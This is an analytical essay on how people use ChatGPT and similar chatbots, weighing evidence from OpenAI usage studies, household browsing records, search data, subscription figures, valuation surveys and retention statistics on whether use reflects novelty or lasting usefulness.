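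The researchers then counted the labels. The earlier messages matter because "make it shorter" could refer to a poem or a sales report. Deming (2025) explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane* that they didn't label whole conversations because many people keep a single endless one that jumps between subjects. The model also had no information about the user, so labeling a question about photosynthesis involved guesswork, since it could come from a teacher preparing a lesson or a parent helping with homework.

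The researchers checked the labels against the judgements of people who had read 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. A critique on the website Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that these readers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on topic was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two people would agree on a fifth of conversations by chance, a score of 0.46 means that they agreed on about 57%. Many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring topics, such as advice and information, so the combined share of such topics is more reliable than the split between them.

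Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. OpenAI's announcement gives 1.5 million conversations, and a summary from Harvard gives about 1.1 million. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, on the education site DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages and over 1.1 million conversations. OpenAI's announcement therefore seems to have counted messages as conversations, and 1.1 million is the better figure. The difference has little effect on the results, because with a sample of 1.1 million the margin of error for a share of 28% is less than 0.1 percentage points. Labelling mistakes matter far more than chance.

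### Mostly everyday errands

Three broad topics made up 78% of messages.

| Topic | Share of messages | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring and teaching (10.2%), how-to advice, health and fitness, ideas |
| Writing | 28.1% | Editing or criticising text the user supplies (10.6%), translation (4.5%), drafting |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Facts, products to buy, recipes |
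| Everything else | 22.3% | Programming (4.2%), relationships and personal reflection (1.9%), pictures and other media |

People had to do most of these tasks before chatbots existed and will have to do them again, as one would expect if usefulness drives use. More than half of the writing requests are for editing or translation, so people ask ChatGPT to work on existing text more often than to write something new.

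The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means having ChatGPT produce something, and "expressing" means stating a view or feeling without wanting either. A user who wants advice on wording a complaint to a landlord is asking, one who tells ChatGPT to write it is doing, and one who just complains about the landlord is expressing. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Asking and doing had been level in mid-2024, but by July 2025 asking had reached 52%.

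The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. People still used ChatGPT for work much more than before. Deming reports that work messages grew 3.4-fold in that time, while other messages grew eightfold. Similarly, technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5%, but requests for it more than doubled because total messages grew almost sixfold.

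Newcomers with different interests account for only part of the shift away from work. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use, or more than 13 points of the 20-point rise, came from changes within sign-up cohorts. In OpenAI's *How People Really Use ChatGPT* (2025), a recorded discussion, Deming says the first users came for coding and writing at work and later discovered uses in the rest of their lives. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would look the same if some users had moved their work messages to an account their employer bought, because the study covers only consumer accounts.

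At work, people in very different occupations used ChatGPT in similar ways. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers matched some users to employment records in a secure system that released only totals. The paper reports no results for groups of fewer than 100 users. Making decisions and solving problems was one of the two most common work activities in every occupation with enough data to rank at least two activities. It ranked above selling among salespeople and above teaching among educators.

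### Who joined later

ChatGPT's early users were mostly men, judging by their first names. By mid-2025, 52% of the users whose names OpenAI could classify had typically feminine names. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) still reports a share above half. The method is rough because the same name can suggest different genders in different countries (Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany), and because OpenAI leaves out people with ambiguous names.

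OpenAI's records show that ChatGPT has lost its male majority, but not that the gender gap has closed for chatbots in general. Surveys that show men ahead on generative AI as a whole can also be right, because men may use more of the rival products, as they did in Pew's survey.

ChatGPT use also spread to poorer countries, where it started from a low level. By May 2025, it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. ChatGPT was reaching people well beyond its first enthusiasts, although these figures alone can't show how long new users stayed.

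### How to read the cohort curves

The study's most direct evidence on novelty is a chart of messages per user, with a line for each group of users who signed up in the same period. Each line shows whether that group's use fell as ChatGPT became familiar, as a novelty effect would predict. Comparing the lines at a single date shows whether early joiners use ChatGPT more than late ones when everyone has the same models available.

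*How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, concludes from the chart that the earliest users send the most messages and that use has grown in every cohort. If novelty were driving use, we would expect close to the opposite. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, is more cautious. He notes that use among established users levelled off in the last quarter of the data, leaving new sign-ups to drive growth. Both readings can be right, since use could have grown for two years and then levelled off. The flattening may also be partly seasonal, since Deming says that requests for tutoring follow the school year and the data end in summer. Even if it was permanent, use would have settled at a high level, as we would expect if people found chatbots useful but not if novelty were their only appeal.

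The rise may have happened because people found more things to do with ChatGPT or because OpenAI improved it. A better product is the more likely cause if all the lines turn upwards on the same date, while users finding more things to do is more likely if each line turns upwards after the same number of months of use. In practice, both happen at once.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked users from their first month and found that six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start. They had also tried twice as many different tasks, out of 53 that the software can recognise. The sample was one in a thousand of the accounts opened between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, and the records ran to the end of May. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, so the six-month results come from less than a quarter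 of the sign-up period.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted people who had stopped, and the meaning of the 50% depends on this. Suppose half of a cohort had left after six months, and had started out sending as many messages as everyone else.

- If the leavers count as zeros, the remaining half must be sending three times as many messages as at first, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
- If the average leaves them out, the whole cohort is sending a quarter fewer messages than at first, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

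The first result would be strong evidence against a novelty effect, while the second would be compatible with a novelty effect in half of the people who joined. The same question applies to any chart of messages per user, including the one from 2025.

The doubling in tasks is weaker evidence because OpenAI counts every task a person has ever tried, so the total can't fall. Someone who tried three things in the first month and three more in the second, then never opened ChatGPT again, would still be counted as having doubled their tasks.

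### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI now publishes regular figures on use under the name Signals, with the same labels as the 2025 study. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples from all messages, while the study took one message from each conversation. Long conversations therefore count for more in Signals. If nine people each send one message asking a factual question and a tenth sends 11 messages while drafting a letter, writing would be 10% of the sample by the study's method but 55% (11 of 20 messages) by the new one. A difference between a 2025 figure and a 2026 one may come from this change in sampling.

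OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something when they use it for work. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. The article describes a shift from using ChatGPT for answers to using it to get things done, but its figures don't establish one because they compare work and non-work use over the same period. The article may be right about the direction, but the last published change over time, in the 2025 study, was toward asking.

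The clearest change in 2026 is in pictures and other media, which OpenAI calls its fastest-growing use. This use reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. People over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in nearly every country, and their share rose by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. The split between work and other uses followed its earlier trend in the first quarter.

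Technical work is harder to track because OpenAI's figures leave out Codex, its separate tool for programmers. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, the figures probably understate both business and technical use. A fall in programming questions on ChatGPT may only mean that programmers have found a tool that suits them better.

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025 by device and time of day. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour and in every month, and people wanted advice as well as facts. On desktop computers, work and technical questions dominated during office hours (GeekWire, 2025). Philosophical questions became more common late at night, and requests for personal advice peaked around Valentine's Day (*Microsoft study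 shows people use AI very differently at different times*, DeepLearning.AI). Over the year, conversations moved away from work and technology towards social and personal matters, much as they had on ChatGPT.

These rhythms suggest that people turn to Copilot when something in their lives prompts them to. Someone who was only testing it would have little reason to ask about a relationship in mid-February in particular. But the records combine millions of people, and a topic can stay popular for months even if each person asks about it only once. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) compares such studies to satellite pictures of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets.

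Both studies leave out workplace accounts. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chat for businesses, found that nearly a quarter of use was editing text, about a tenth was general questions, and only 1.5% was data analysis. Employees given Copilot by their employer thus use it for much of what people choose to do with ChatGPT, but they do more editing.

Anthropic's Claude has more technical users. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that its most common uses were coding, writing and research. In 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index recorded more conversations in which people handed over a whole task, which seems to contradict the growth in people asking ChatGPT questions. Deming's explanation is that the index covers only messages that match a job task, and that people mostly have ChatGPT produce things when they are working.

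### Who is missing, and whether the answers helped

OpenAI and Microsoft both benefit if their products look useful, and outsiders can't check how they labeled users' messages, which are private. Conversations that users chose to donate allow a partial check. A second paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) sorted donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into OpenAI's 24 topics. The researchers also used software to group the chats without preset topics and found 36 to 53 groups in each country, including local uses that OpenAI's list doesn't distinguish.

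OpenAI's data omits people who matter to the question of novelty. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that the 2025 study leaves out several groups, including users under 18 and people who aren't logged in. Someone who tries ChatGPT twice without an account and then loses interest is a clear case of novelty, but would never appear in the data. The sampling for Signals also removes conversations that users have deleted, which may include a disproportionate share of jokes and embarrassing questions. These gaps probably make ChatGPT's use look more practical than it is, though including schoolchildren would also have added homework.

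The number of practical requests doesn't show whether the answers were useful. Someone who asks how to fix a boiler, gets bad advice and asks four more times has sent five requests for practical guidance. More messages per user can therefore reflect failed answers as well as satisfied users, although people are unlikely to put up with failure for years.

Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, they report that asking messages scored better than doing messages, both in users' own feedback and when software judged users' reactions. The software's scores deserve little weight, because people who judged the quality of the same exchanges agreed barely more than chance would predict (0.13), so there was almost no agreed standard for the software to match. Users' feedback is more direct, but they give it straight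 after reading the answer, often before they can know whether it was right.

Deming gives an example of help that only the user could judge. He had ChatGPT write a 15-page comparison of assisted-living homes in New England for his parents, taking into account their budget and their wish to be near nature. He estimated that it saved him a month of work and said he would have paid several thousand dollars for it. The software would have labeled his request as one for guidance or for writing, and would have given it the same label if the reply had been useless.

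### Play and companionship

The small share of messages about relationships surprised people who had read that therapy and companionship were the leading use of generative AI. A *Harvard Business Review* article had reached that conclusion from posts on forums such as Reddit and Quora, which are a poor guide to ordinary use because people are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that converted a recipe to metric.

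The 1.9% is a share of messages, however, and the share of people is probably higher. In Pew's survey, 20% of American chatbot users said they had used one for emotional support or advice. If 100 typical ChatGPT users each sent 26 messages a week, about 49 of their 2,600 messages would be about relationships and personal reflection. If 20 of those users sent all 49, each would send two or three a week. The two figures are compatible, and suggest that many people occasionally bring a personal problem to a chatbot they mostly use for other things.

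Labelling errors could also change such a small share considerably. If the software wrongly put just 1% of all other messages in this category, about half of the 1.9% would be mistakes. It could equally miss a lonely person who talks about football every night for company. ChatGPT's records exclude companionship apps, whose users may have no need to raise the subject with ChatGPT.

Play was more prominent in an earlier collection. Willison (2024) describes a *Washington Post* analysis of 458 queries from WildChat, in which creative writing and role-play made up 21% and homework 18%. WildChat's users were different people using a different service, and they had agreed to make their conversations public, which would put off anyone with a tax question or a medical worry. The contrast with ChatGPT is therefore not evidence that people moved from play to practical tasks over time.

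Among playful uses, image generation is the most likely to be driven by novelty. Its share of messages rose after OpenAI released its new image generator. This is consistent with a novelty effect, but by the summer of 2026 too little time had passed to tell whether the rise would last. Other entertainment looks more like an ordinary leisure activity, since Copilot conversations about it dropped sharply during the working day.

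Novelty is even less likely to explain companionship, which involves returning to the chatbot repeatedly. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a year has found something they want, whether or not it is good for them, unlike someone who may stop after an evening of testing whether it can be a friend. According to the available figures, people who use it for companionship in this way account for very little of ChatGPT's use.

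## What browsing records and payments show

Browsing records can show what people did online before they first used a chatbot and which websites they stopped visiting afterwards. A chatbot company's own records can't, because they begin with a person's first message. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) followed more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The households let Comscore, a company that measures website audiences, record what they did on their home computers in return for free software and similar rewards. The records begin almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so the researchers could see what each household had used the web for, which households then took up ChatGPT, and what changed.

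### Which households had tasks for a chatbot

If people use chatbots because they are useful, the households that adopt them should be the ones that already had tasks suited to a chatbot. Blank and colleagues used a score they call exposure to measure whether households had such tasks.

1. They took about 160,000 of the most visited websites and had a language model list the five main things people do on each.
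2. The model judged whether ChatGPT could do each of the five, which gave every site a score from 0 to 5. Facebook scored 0, YouTube 1, Google 3, the job site Indeed 4 and Wikipedia 5.
3. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time in 2021 that went to sites scoring 4 or 5. A household that browsed for 60 hours a month and spent six of them on such sites has an exposure of 10%, which is close to the average.

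The score is rough because it leaves out time on Google. Looking things up is the most common use of chatbots, so the score probably misses some households that had many questions to ask.

Exposure still predicted adoption. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 12% of the least exposed third. Age and income explain some of that gap, but among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure still predicted a rise of 2.5 percentage points in adoption by December 2024.

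Novelty doesn't easily explain this pattern, because people who were only curious about ChatGPT could try it whether or not they had been visiting homework sites or searching for jobs. The more exposed households spent 0.59% of their browsing time on ChatGPT, compared with 0.27% in the least exposed third. They also used it more once they had adopted it, since dividing by the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT gives roughly 3% of browsing time per adopting household, compared with a little over 2% among the least exposed.

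But exposure explains only a small part of who adopted. A one standard deviation increase in exposure, a large difference equivalent to going from 5% to 18%, raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, when 16.3% of all households had adopted. Many households with few suitable tasks tried ChatGPT anyway, and some may well have done so out of curiosity.

### Using exposure to measure what adoption changes

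Between 2022 and 2024, leisure browsing grew about 48% more among households that adopted ChatGPT than among those that didn't, and browsing for practical purposes, which Blank and colleagues call "productive", grew about 71% more. However, ChatGPT may not have caused either difference. Someone who loses a job, for example, might start using ChatGPT for cover letters, but would spend more time on job sites even without it.

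Economists address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that makes some people more likely to adopt but has no other effect on the outcome. A lottery for free subscriptions would be ideal. Winners would be more likely to use the chatbot, and because winning is random, any later difference between winners and losers must come from that extra use. The researchers had no lottery, so they used exposure, which is based on the websites a household visited in 2021 and can't have been changed by a job loss in 2023.

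The calculation divides the difference in leisure browsing by the difference in adoption. Suppose one standard deviation more exposure is associated with 2.5 points more adoption and a 0.75-point rise in the share of browsing time spent on leisure (an invented figure). Across 100 households, the rises in leisure share total 75 points. If exposure affects leisure only through ChatGPT, the 2.5 extra adopters must account for all 75, an average of 30 points each (0.75 / 0.025).

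The published results, from 42,886 households, are close to this example.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Leisure share of browsing time | Up 30.7 points |
| Productive share of browsing time | Down 21.5 points |
| Time on leisure sites | Up 151 log points |
| Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT | Up 1 log point |
| All browsing time | Up 124 log points |

A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale. Log points are almost the same as percentages only when the numbers are small. An increase of 151 log points multiplies the original amount by *e* (about 2.718) to the power 1.51, which is about 4.5. On this estimate, a household that adopted ChatGPT spent about four and a half times as long on leisure sites as it otherwise would have, while its productive browsing hardly changed.

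Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT let people finish practical tasks faster and spend the time they saved on leisure. The table shows no fall in productive time, but they argue that it should have risen. When rain keeps people indoors and they browse more, each 1% of extra browsing brings about 1.4% more leisure browsing and 0.9% more productive browsing. By that pattern, the rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of 102 log points in productive browsing, but the actual rise was 1. The researchers attribute the difference to greater efficiency, and estimate that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at practical tasks online.

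### How far to trust the estimate

A fourfold rise in leisure browsing is hard to believe. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent only 2% to 3% of their browsing time on it, which seems too little to change the rest of their browsing that much.

The estimate is also very imprecise. Its margin of error for leisure browsing runs from an 11% increase to an eighteenfold increase. For productive browsing, the margin includes both a fall of more than half and a doubling, so "unchanged" means only that the researchers couldn't detect a change. Results for smaller groups show how unstable the method is. Among low-income households, the leisure estimate converts to a 93-fold increase.

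The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Leisure sites took up less than a fifth of browsing time in 2021. If a household spent a fifth of its browsing time on leisure, and only that part grew, by a factor of 4.5, its total browsing would grow by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 4.5, or 1.7, but the estimate is 3.5. The estimates average logarithms across different households, so they needn't agree exactly, but a discrepancy this large suggests a lot of noise.

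Small errors matter so much because the method divides by a small number. Before that division, one standard deviation more exposure went with about 4% more leisure browsing. Dividing by 0.025 multiplies that 4% by 40, along with the effect of any other differences between more and less exposed households.

One such difference could be school. The most exposed sites include many for pupils and students, such as Quizlet, and in 2021 many students were still learning from home. By 2024, some had left school and had more time for games, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for the kinds of site each household visited in 2021. They also found that more and less exposed households had similar trends during 2022, and that the gap in leisure opened mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use rose sharply. This makes the school explanation less likely, but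 pupils leaving school in 2023 could produce much the same timing.

The lack of phone data probably inflates the estimate further. In a February 2024 survey that the researchers cite, 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT, but the home computer records showed use in only 12% of households by that spring. Many people must have used it on phones or at work. If exposure raised adoption on all devices by 5 points instead of 2.5, the effect on the leisure share would be half as large, at about 15 points. Missing phone data could also distort the leisure figures, since a household that switches from watching videos on a phone to a laptop would appear to gain leisure time.

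The direction of the change is better supported than its size. The leisure share rose in every age and income group examined, although in some groups the increase could be due to chance. A cautious reading is that households with more tasks suited to ChatGPT adopted it more, then shifted their home browsing somewhat towards leisure.

### What people were doing around each visit

When people opened ChatGPT is simpler evidence of its usefulness, because it doesn't depend on the instrumental variable. Blank and colleagues divided browsing from 2022 to 2024 into 3.6 million half-hour periods and looked at those that included a visit to ChatGPT. Households spent 80% of the time in these periods on productive sites and 8% on leisure sites. Similar households that never used ChatGPT spent about 55% of their time on productive sites and 21% on leisure sites when browsing at the same time of day and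 on the same day of the week.

Google accounts for much of the difference. Its share was 16 points higher than usual around visits to ChatGPT, and the researchers count all time on Google as productive, even looking up a football score. But more clearly productive sites were also unusually common, including the school platform Instructure, the design tool Canva and the job site Indeed, while YouTube and Facebook were unusually rare. People seem to have opened ChatGPT mostly during a task and much less often while amusing themselves, which conversation records also suggest.

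People also used Wikipedia less than usual around these visits, perhaps because ChatGPT had already answered their question. A weakness of this method is that browsing records don't reveal a person's purpose when a chatbot completely replaces other websites.

### A gap that widened in points

Younger and richer households adopted ChatGPT faster, as in the surveys, and the browsing records show how the gaps changed over a year.

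| Share of households that had used ChatGPT | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Older | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Younger | 14.1% | 24.1% |

The income gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points and the age gap from 7.8 to 13.5. Blank and colleagues describe this as a growing "generative AI divide". But adoption grew proportionally faster among low-income households (87%) than high-income ones (69%), and at about the same rate among young and old households. The data end in December 2024, when adoption was still low everywhere, so later surveys are a better guide to the gaps today.

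### A slow fall in web searches

Search engines are the most obvious of the older tools that chatbots might replace. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (2025), presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, Padilla, Lam and colleagues studied whether chatbot users searched less. They used Comscore's clickstream data, which record the sequence of web addresses a browser calls up, for desktop browsing in 2022 and 2023. They counted people as adopters if they visited ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) at least once a week for three consecutive weeks, and found 2,041 adopters.

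The researchers compared people who had already started using a chatbot with people who would start later. For example, they could compare someone who started in February with someone who started in October, looking at both over the summer. Both eventually chose to use a chatbot, so they should be more alike than users and people who never started. Holidays and news events affect both, so those effects cancel out. The researchers also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, in case people were spending more or less time at their computers.

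Before they started using chatbots, people made an average of 32.7 searches a week. That number hardly changed from the fourth week of chatbot use to about the twentieth. After that, it was lower by 7.1 searches a week, or 22%.

| Type of search | Weekly average before adoption | Change from week 20 | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% |
| Containing a question word, such as "how" | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
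| Long | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| Only the name of a website | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% |

Padilla and colleagues emphasise that people kept searching for the names of websites, which chatbots couldn't link to at the time. But they estimate that these searches fell by 30%, much like the others. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, but it doesn't show that nothing changed, so it isn't good evidence that people replaced only the searches a chatbot could handle. The fall in all searches is also only just distinguishable from no change, with a margin of error that runs from almost no fall to 14 fewer searches a week.

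People used chatbots for months alongside their usual searches before they began to search less. If novelty had drawn them away from search engines, searches would have dropped at once and recovered as the chatbot became familiar. The delay may instead reflect usefulness. The researchers think people needed time to learn what a chatbot was good for. Chatbots also improved during 2023, so some people may have switched when the answers got better.

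The summer holiday could also explain the delay. Students were among the earliest adopters, and those who started in February or March would have reached week 20 during the holiday, when they have less to look up. If later adopters included fewer students, the comparison wouldn't remove this effect. The fall remained when Padilla and colleagues left out the earliest adopters, which makes it less likely that one unusual group produced it. The estimates drift back up after about week 35, but few people had adopted early enough to be followed that long, so the later estimates are too noisy to show whether anyone returned to search engines.

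This study counts only committed users as adopters, not people who tried a chatbot once or twice and lost interest, so it can't show how common it was to replace searches among everyone who tried one. Even before they began using chatbots, the adopters made about four times as many searches as the average regular web user in Comscore's records. By the standards of 2023, they were probably closer to enthusiasts than to the general public.

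The household study, which covers a longer period, offers some support. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT cut the share of browsing time spent on search sites by 18 points, though with a margin of error of about 16 points. Both studies use Comscore's records and miss searches on phones, so they could have the same errors.

### How many users pay

Most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that this is one paying subscriber for every twelve weekly users.

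The paying share of users has probably grown since February, but by less than the apparent doubling in subscribers suggests. The 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February were all on individual plans, while the new figure includes business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives a separate February figure of 9 million paying business users. Adding them makes 59 million, or 6.6% of the 900 million weekly users at the time, compared with 8.3% in December.

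OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are individuals. Employees with business accounts didn't decide to buy them, so fewer than one in twelve users have chosen to spend their own money. The totals also don't show how many people renew, which is a better sign of usefulness.

### What people would want for giving up chatbots

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so economists have looked for other ways to measure how much people value the tools. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. With hundreds of answers for each amount, the researchers can draw a curve of how many people would keep their access at every price.

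The median is the amount at which half of users would agree to give up chatbots, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500. If nine users in ten would give up chatbots for $5 and the tenth would want $500, the median is $5 and the mean is $54.50.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean value per month | $98 | $124.50 |

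The large gap between the median and the mean shows that a minority of users value chatbots highly, while the typical user values them little. In March 2026, half of users would have given them up for a month for about the price of a lunch. The median was even lower in December 2024, at 52 cents in a smaller survey of 502 people.

This increase is some evidence against novelty, but not conclusive, because the researchers surveyed different people each time. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the value per user then fell slightly between March and July 2026, the date of the most recent survey. The fall could be due to chance or to new users who don't yet do much with chatbots.

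Frequency of use was the best predictor of how much people valued chatbots among the factors the researchers measured. The median valuation was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, after adjusting for other differences. Using chatbots for work added $9. Older users valued chatbots slightly more than younger users with similar habits, which doesn't fit well with the idea that chatbots appeal mostly to young enthusiasts.

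Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the total benefit to users at $172 billion a year by multiplying the mean by 115 million American users and by 12 months. Economists call this benefit consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. For comparison, they cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on generative AI in 2025. For 2024, Collis and Brynjolfsson compared a surplus of $97 billion with American revenue of about $7 billion, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

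These totals are less reliable than the medians because they depend heavily on the few people who want large sums. The $500 limit makes the mean too low, since 12% of people refused even that much. But the curve may make it too high. If a curve of the type the researchers used had the same median and mean, about 17% of users would refuse $500, more than the 12% who did.

The answers are also hypothetical. Nobody had to give up a chatbot, and people may refuse $50 more readily when no one is actually offering it. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Collis et al., 2018), an earlier paper on the same method, checked such answers against experiments in which people had to give up Facebook to be paid. A similar test with chatbots would be more convincing than another survey, and would also show whether people missed them as much as they expected to.

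### Why few people pay for something they value

About 44% of American users would refuse $20 to go without chatbots for a month, based on the fitted curve, yet only one in twelve ChatGPT users worldwide has a paid plan. These figures are compatible because giving up chatbots for money and paying for a plan are different choices.

The main reason is that people can use a chatbot for free. Someone deciding whether to subscribe compares the paid version with the free one, while someone in the experiment compares having a chatbot with having none. Suppose the free version is worth $40 a month to a person, the paid version is worth $50, and a subscription costs $20. The person won't subscribe, because the paid version adds only $10 of value, but would want at least $40 a month to give up chatbots. Competition has a similar effect, because someone who won't pay for ChatGPT can use Gemini for free,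 while people in the experiment give up both.

People also tend to demand more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The experiment measures the amount people demand and a subscription measures the amount they would pay, so the two would probably differ even without a free version.

The figures also describe different people. OpenAI counts users worldwide, including many in countries where a subscription costs a large part of a month's pay. Among the Americans in the March 2026 survey, 25.5% had access to a paid subscription, some perhaps through an employer.

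Subscribers valued access only slightly more than other people who used chatbots equally often and for similar purposes. The difference in the median was $2.90 a month. This may be because a subscriber who gives up chatbots also saves the fee. Someone who gets $50 of value from a $20 subscription would lose only $30 by stopping, so they could reasonably accept less money to stop than a free user who gets $40 of value.

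## Whether the same people keep using chatbots

The number of people using a chatbot can rise every month even if nearly half of those who try it give up. Suppose 100 people start each month, and half of each group quits after one month while the other half stays for good. There are 100 users in the first month and 150 in the second (100 newcomers and 50 who stayed), and the total then rises by 50 a month. In the twelfth month it reaches 650, made up of 100 newcomers and 50 people from each of the eleven earlier groups. By then, 1,200 people have tried the chatbot and 550 of them have left.

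The number of chatbot users can grow even if nobody stays for more than a month, as long as more newcomers arrive each month than the month before. ChatGPT is too big for that, because it has had roughly a billion weekly users over the past year, and replacing them all every month would take about 12 billion newcomers, more than the world's population. But many people could still be leaving after a month or two without this being visible in ChatGPT's totals or in repeated polls of different people. To find out how many stay, researchers have to follow the same people.

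### The case for novelty in 2023

Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% in June 2023, the first fall since its launch, according to Similarweb estimates reported in *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says* (Pastis, 2023). Similarweb also estimated that the site had 5.7% fewer visitors than in May, so visits per visitor fell by about 4% (0.903 / 0.943 = 0.958). More than half of the drop in visits came from people staying away, and the rest from people visiting less often.

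François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attributed the fall to the summer holidays, noting that Google searches for ChatGPT had fallen while searches for the video game Minecraft had risen. Sam Gilbert, a data scientist, found that homework was the second most common use people mentioned in searches about ChatGPT, after job applications. But Chollet still concluded that ChatGPT's adoption was stagnating, because a product that is spreading quickly normally gains enough new users to hide a seasonal dip. Facebook did so in its early summers, even though its users were students.

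If the holidays caused the fall, it is evidence that pupils found ChatGPT useful. A pupil who stops using it when homework stops doesn't need it over the summer, and will probably need it again in September. Chollet's conclusion turned out to be wrong, since ChatGPT had about eight times as many weekly users two years later. But that growth doesn't show whether the people who left in June came back.

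According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, Similarweb's figures show that ChatGPT's web traffic levelled off again in September 2025, while Gemini's grew somewhat. But OpenAI's count of weekly users rose by 100 million between October and late February. Counts of website visits exclude people who use the phone app, so they are a poor guide to whether people are losing interest.

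Phone apps provided stronger evidence for novelty, because analysts could count how many people still used an app a month after downloading it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked in its 2023 essay *Generative AI's Act Two* whether people keep using generative AI apps, and answered "Not really". Schwartz's *Generative AI Apps Struggle With Retention and Engagement* gives figures from the essay's charts.

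| App | One-month retention | Daily users as a share of monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56% | 14% |
| Median generative AI app | 42% | 14% |
| Median established app | 63% | 51% |
| YouTube | 85% | 64% |

The last column is also the share of days on which the average monthly user opens the app. The average ChatGPT user opened it on about four days in a 30-day month (0.14 × 30), and the average YouTube user opened YouTube on about 19.

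The comparison with YouTube probably makes ChatGPT look worse at keeping users than it was. Most people who downloaded YouTube in 2023 already knew they liked it, and some were setting up a new phone, while many people who downloaded ChatGPT were trying it for the first time. ChatGPT also kept a larger share of its users than the popular game Candy Crush, which kept 48%.

A one-month figure also doesn't show how many people keep using chatbots in the long run. If 44% of the remaining users left every month, about one in a thousand would be left after a year (0.56^12 ≈ 0.00095). If nobody left after the first month, 56% would still be using them. Novelty would explain the first pattern well but not the second.

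Sequoia Capital described the first wave of AI apps as "novelty apps" that showed off the technology. It thought people weren't yet finding enough value in them to use them every day, but it expected better products to keep users.

### What happened next

ChatGPT's users now seem to come back much more often than in 2023. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, cites data from the measurement firm Yipit in which daily users were 36% of monthly users for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini. The average monthly user therefore opened ChatGPT on about 11 days a month, compared with four in the 2023 figures. The two sets of figures may cover different devices, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

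Like average use per person, this ratio rises when casual users leave. If an app has 100 monthly users, 14 of whom use it on a typical day, and 50 who hardly ever open it stop using it, the ratio doubles to 28%. That can't be the main reason ChatGPT's ratio rose, because it gained hundreds of millions of users over the period, but it means the ratio doesn't measure retention.

In May 2025, Evans pointed out in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* that Sam Altman always quoted the number of weekly ChatGPT users, although social media companies had learned to judge themselves by daily users. If people use ChatGPT only once a week, Evans asked, "is it really working for you?"

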